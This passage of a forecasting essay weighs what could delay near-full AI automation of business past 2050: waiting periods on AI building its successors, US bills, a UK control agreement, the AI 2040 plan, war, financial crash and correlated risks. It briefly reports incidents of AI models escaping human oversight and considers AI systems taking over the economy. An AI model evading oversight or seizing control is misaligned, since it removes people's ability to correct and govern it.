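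Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though six weeks is a substantial part of the few months separating the leading American companies. He thinks the model behind this figure gives a slightly low estimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned since November.

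A waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model for its own AI research, has a larger effect. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law to prevent AI from building its own successors without human involvement. The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days at first. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates, assuming companies followed the rule throughout.

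| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) got similar results for superintelligence, AI far beyond the best people at everything. The delay is short because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their result checks the arithmetic but not the assumptions.

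Even the longest of these delays is tiny compared with the 15 years needed to move a transformation from 2035 to 2050. A 90-day waiting period would cover less than 2% of that time.

A country acting alone could not go much further without giving up its lead. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and thinks a complete halt is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland wants companies to stop AI research as soon as possible while America seeks a deal with China. Both positions imply that a delay long enough to matter for 2050 would need China's agreement.

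### Laws and agreements

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on advanced AI before Congress, none of which is law. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main requirement | Direct limit on the pace of AI |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluations, without binding federal safety standards | No |
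| MONITOR Act | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and binding standards | Yes, the regulator could cap how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act could in effect ban fully automated AI research. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in mid-2027, they would begin around the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters thought in their November update that a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027 if nobody slowed AI down. Congress is also slow to act on AI bills. Eleven got through House committees over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

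For now, most American limits on AI are voluntary. In September, six AI companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Two weeks earlier, campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told senators that voluntary promises were not enough after a summer of incidents in which AI models escaped human oversight.

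Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office set out the plan in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026). The proposed agreement covers oversight, disclosure and independent checks. It contains no date or speed limit, so it would affect near-full automation mainly by requiring some human work. If one person could oversee what 20 people used to do, human hours would fall to 5% of their old level and the agreement would hardly matter. If one person could oversee the work of only five, hours would fall to 20%, and the agreement would keep the economy well short of near-full automation.

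School bans on AI are a smaller source of delay. New York City banned generative AI for pupils in elementary and middle schools in September, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all its students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). These bans are unlikely to change the date much, since a ten-year-old in either city will be 34 in 2050 and can learn to use a chatbot as an adult, but they show that public bodies are willing to refuse AI outright.

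### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The most ambitious plan for delay is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. The group recommends its main scenario, Plan A, but doesn't predict it. In Plan A, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but America and China agree to delay it until 2040 and verify each other's compliance. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can slow superintelligence until the world is ready, but doesn't believe they can prevent it permanently.

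Plan A assumes a great deal about politics. Leaders in both countries have to accept within a few years that superintelligence is near and dangerous, then trust each other's inspectors for a decade. One commenter on the announcement doubted that politicians think this way, and asked why a government so worried about AI companies would not simply take them over.

In the scenario, the deal severely limits AI progress and robot production, but world output still grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year. By the middle of that decade, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, so automation is nearly complete about 15 years before 2050.

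Delaying superintelligence would not necessarily delay the transformation of business, which can proceed with much less capable AI. To push near-full automation back to 2050, governments would have to restrict ordinary automation as well, or freeze AI at a much lower level of capability and for longer than Plan A proposes, and no government has suggested either.

### War, crash and loss of control

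Epoch AI says that war or an economic downturn, among other things, could break the trend in AI investment. A war over Taiwan would be the most damaging, because factories there make most of the world's advanced chips, and replacing them would take years. If the chance of such a war is 1% a year, the chance of at least one by 2050 is about 21%.

A financial crash would probably cause less delay. The Nasdaq share index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, but people kept adopting the internet. The telephone companies that went bankrupt left behind fibre-optic cables that others used for decades. AI chips would be less useful after a crash, since most will be obsolete within several years. A crash in 2028 might therefore set computing back by five or ten years, enough to move a forecast from 2045 to 2050.

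Loss of control over AI is different because it could make the forecast meaningless. If AI systems took over the economy, machines might do all the work in 2050, but nobody would say that business had been transformed as predicted. Even if people kept control, a serious AI accident could delay the transformation. After the Chernobyl accident, governments cancelled nuclear power stations that had nothing wrong with them, and an AI accident could similarly lead to bans that last for a generation.

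### Why the conditions don't simply multiply

Suppose completing the transformation by 2050 depends on four conditions: AI becomes reliable soon enough, funding and electricity remain available, regulators let AI act unsupervised, and no catastrophe stops progress. If each has an 80% chance and they are independent, the chance of all four is 41%, the same as for the four steps to an early date.

But the conditions are correlated. Reliable AI earns more money, which pays for more computing, and it also gives regulators a reason to ease restrictions. Suppose AI research has a 75% chance of going well. If it does, each condition has a 95% chance of being met, and if it goes badly, each has a 35% chance. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all four rises to 61%.

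Dependence between the conditions can also lower the chance of success. The faster AI improves, the more likely governments are to restrict it and the more likely rival powers are to fight over it. If no two of the four failures could happen together, the chance of success would be only 20%. With 80% for each condition, the overall chance could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how the conditions affect one another. This is the chance of finishing by 2050, so it includes cases where the work was finished by 2040.

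### What to watch

Six measurements would help to narrow the range.

| Indicator | Latest value | Favours an earlier date | Favours a later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| British firms with at least ten staff that use AI extensively | 3.5% (June 2026) | 20% by 2030, 75% by 2035 | 6% by 2030, 11% by 2035 |
| Power demand of the world's data centres | 132 GW (2026) | 290 GW by 2030, 780 GW by 2035 | Under 210 GW by 2030, under 370 GW by 2035 |
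| Industrial robots in use | 4.7 million (end of 2024) | 14 million by 2030, 37 million by 2035 | 8 million by 2030, 12 million by 2035 |
| What AI may do in medicine without a doctor | Renew some prescriptions in Utah | Start treatment in several countries by 2030, and in most rich ones by 2035 | Only renewals in 2030, and a doctor still signs for new treatment in 2035 |
| Yearly growth in American output per hour | 2.1% (third quarter of 2026) | 4% by 2030, 8% by 2035 | Still about 2% in 2035 |
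| Limits on AI research | Voluntary, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait | No binding limits by 2030 | A verified deal between America and China by 2030, still in force in 2035 |

The thresholds for firms come from the logistic curve, using the recent pace of AI adoption for the earlier date and the pace of electric motor adoption for the later one. Those for robots come from comparing growth of 20% a year with the present 9%, and those for power from comparing Gartner's growth rate with the 12% a year required in the rough calculation for desk work. The thresholds for medicine and productivity are judgements.

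Productivity figures deserve little weight in 2030, because many firms may be in the dip of the J-curve, but by 2035 the dip will be a less convincing explanation for weak growth. The type of robot matters as well as the number, since one million robots that could work in any kitchen or warehouse would be much stronger evidence of near-full automation than ten million more welding arms.

The indicators may well point to different dates. If firms and data centres follow the faster path but capable robots are still rare in 2035, firms could finish reorganising work by the late 2030s, and near-full automation could still not arrive by 2050.
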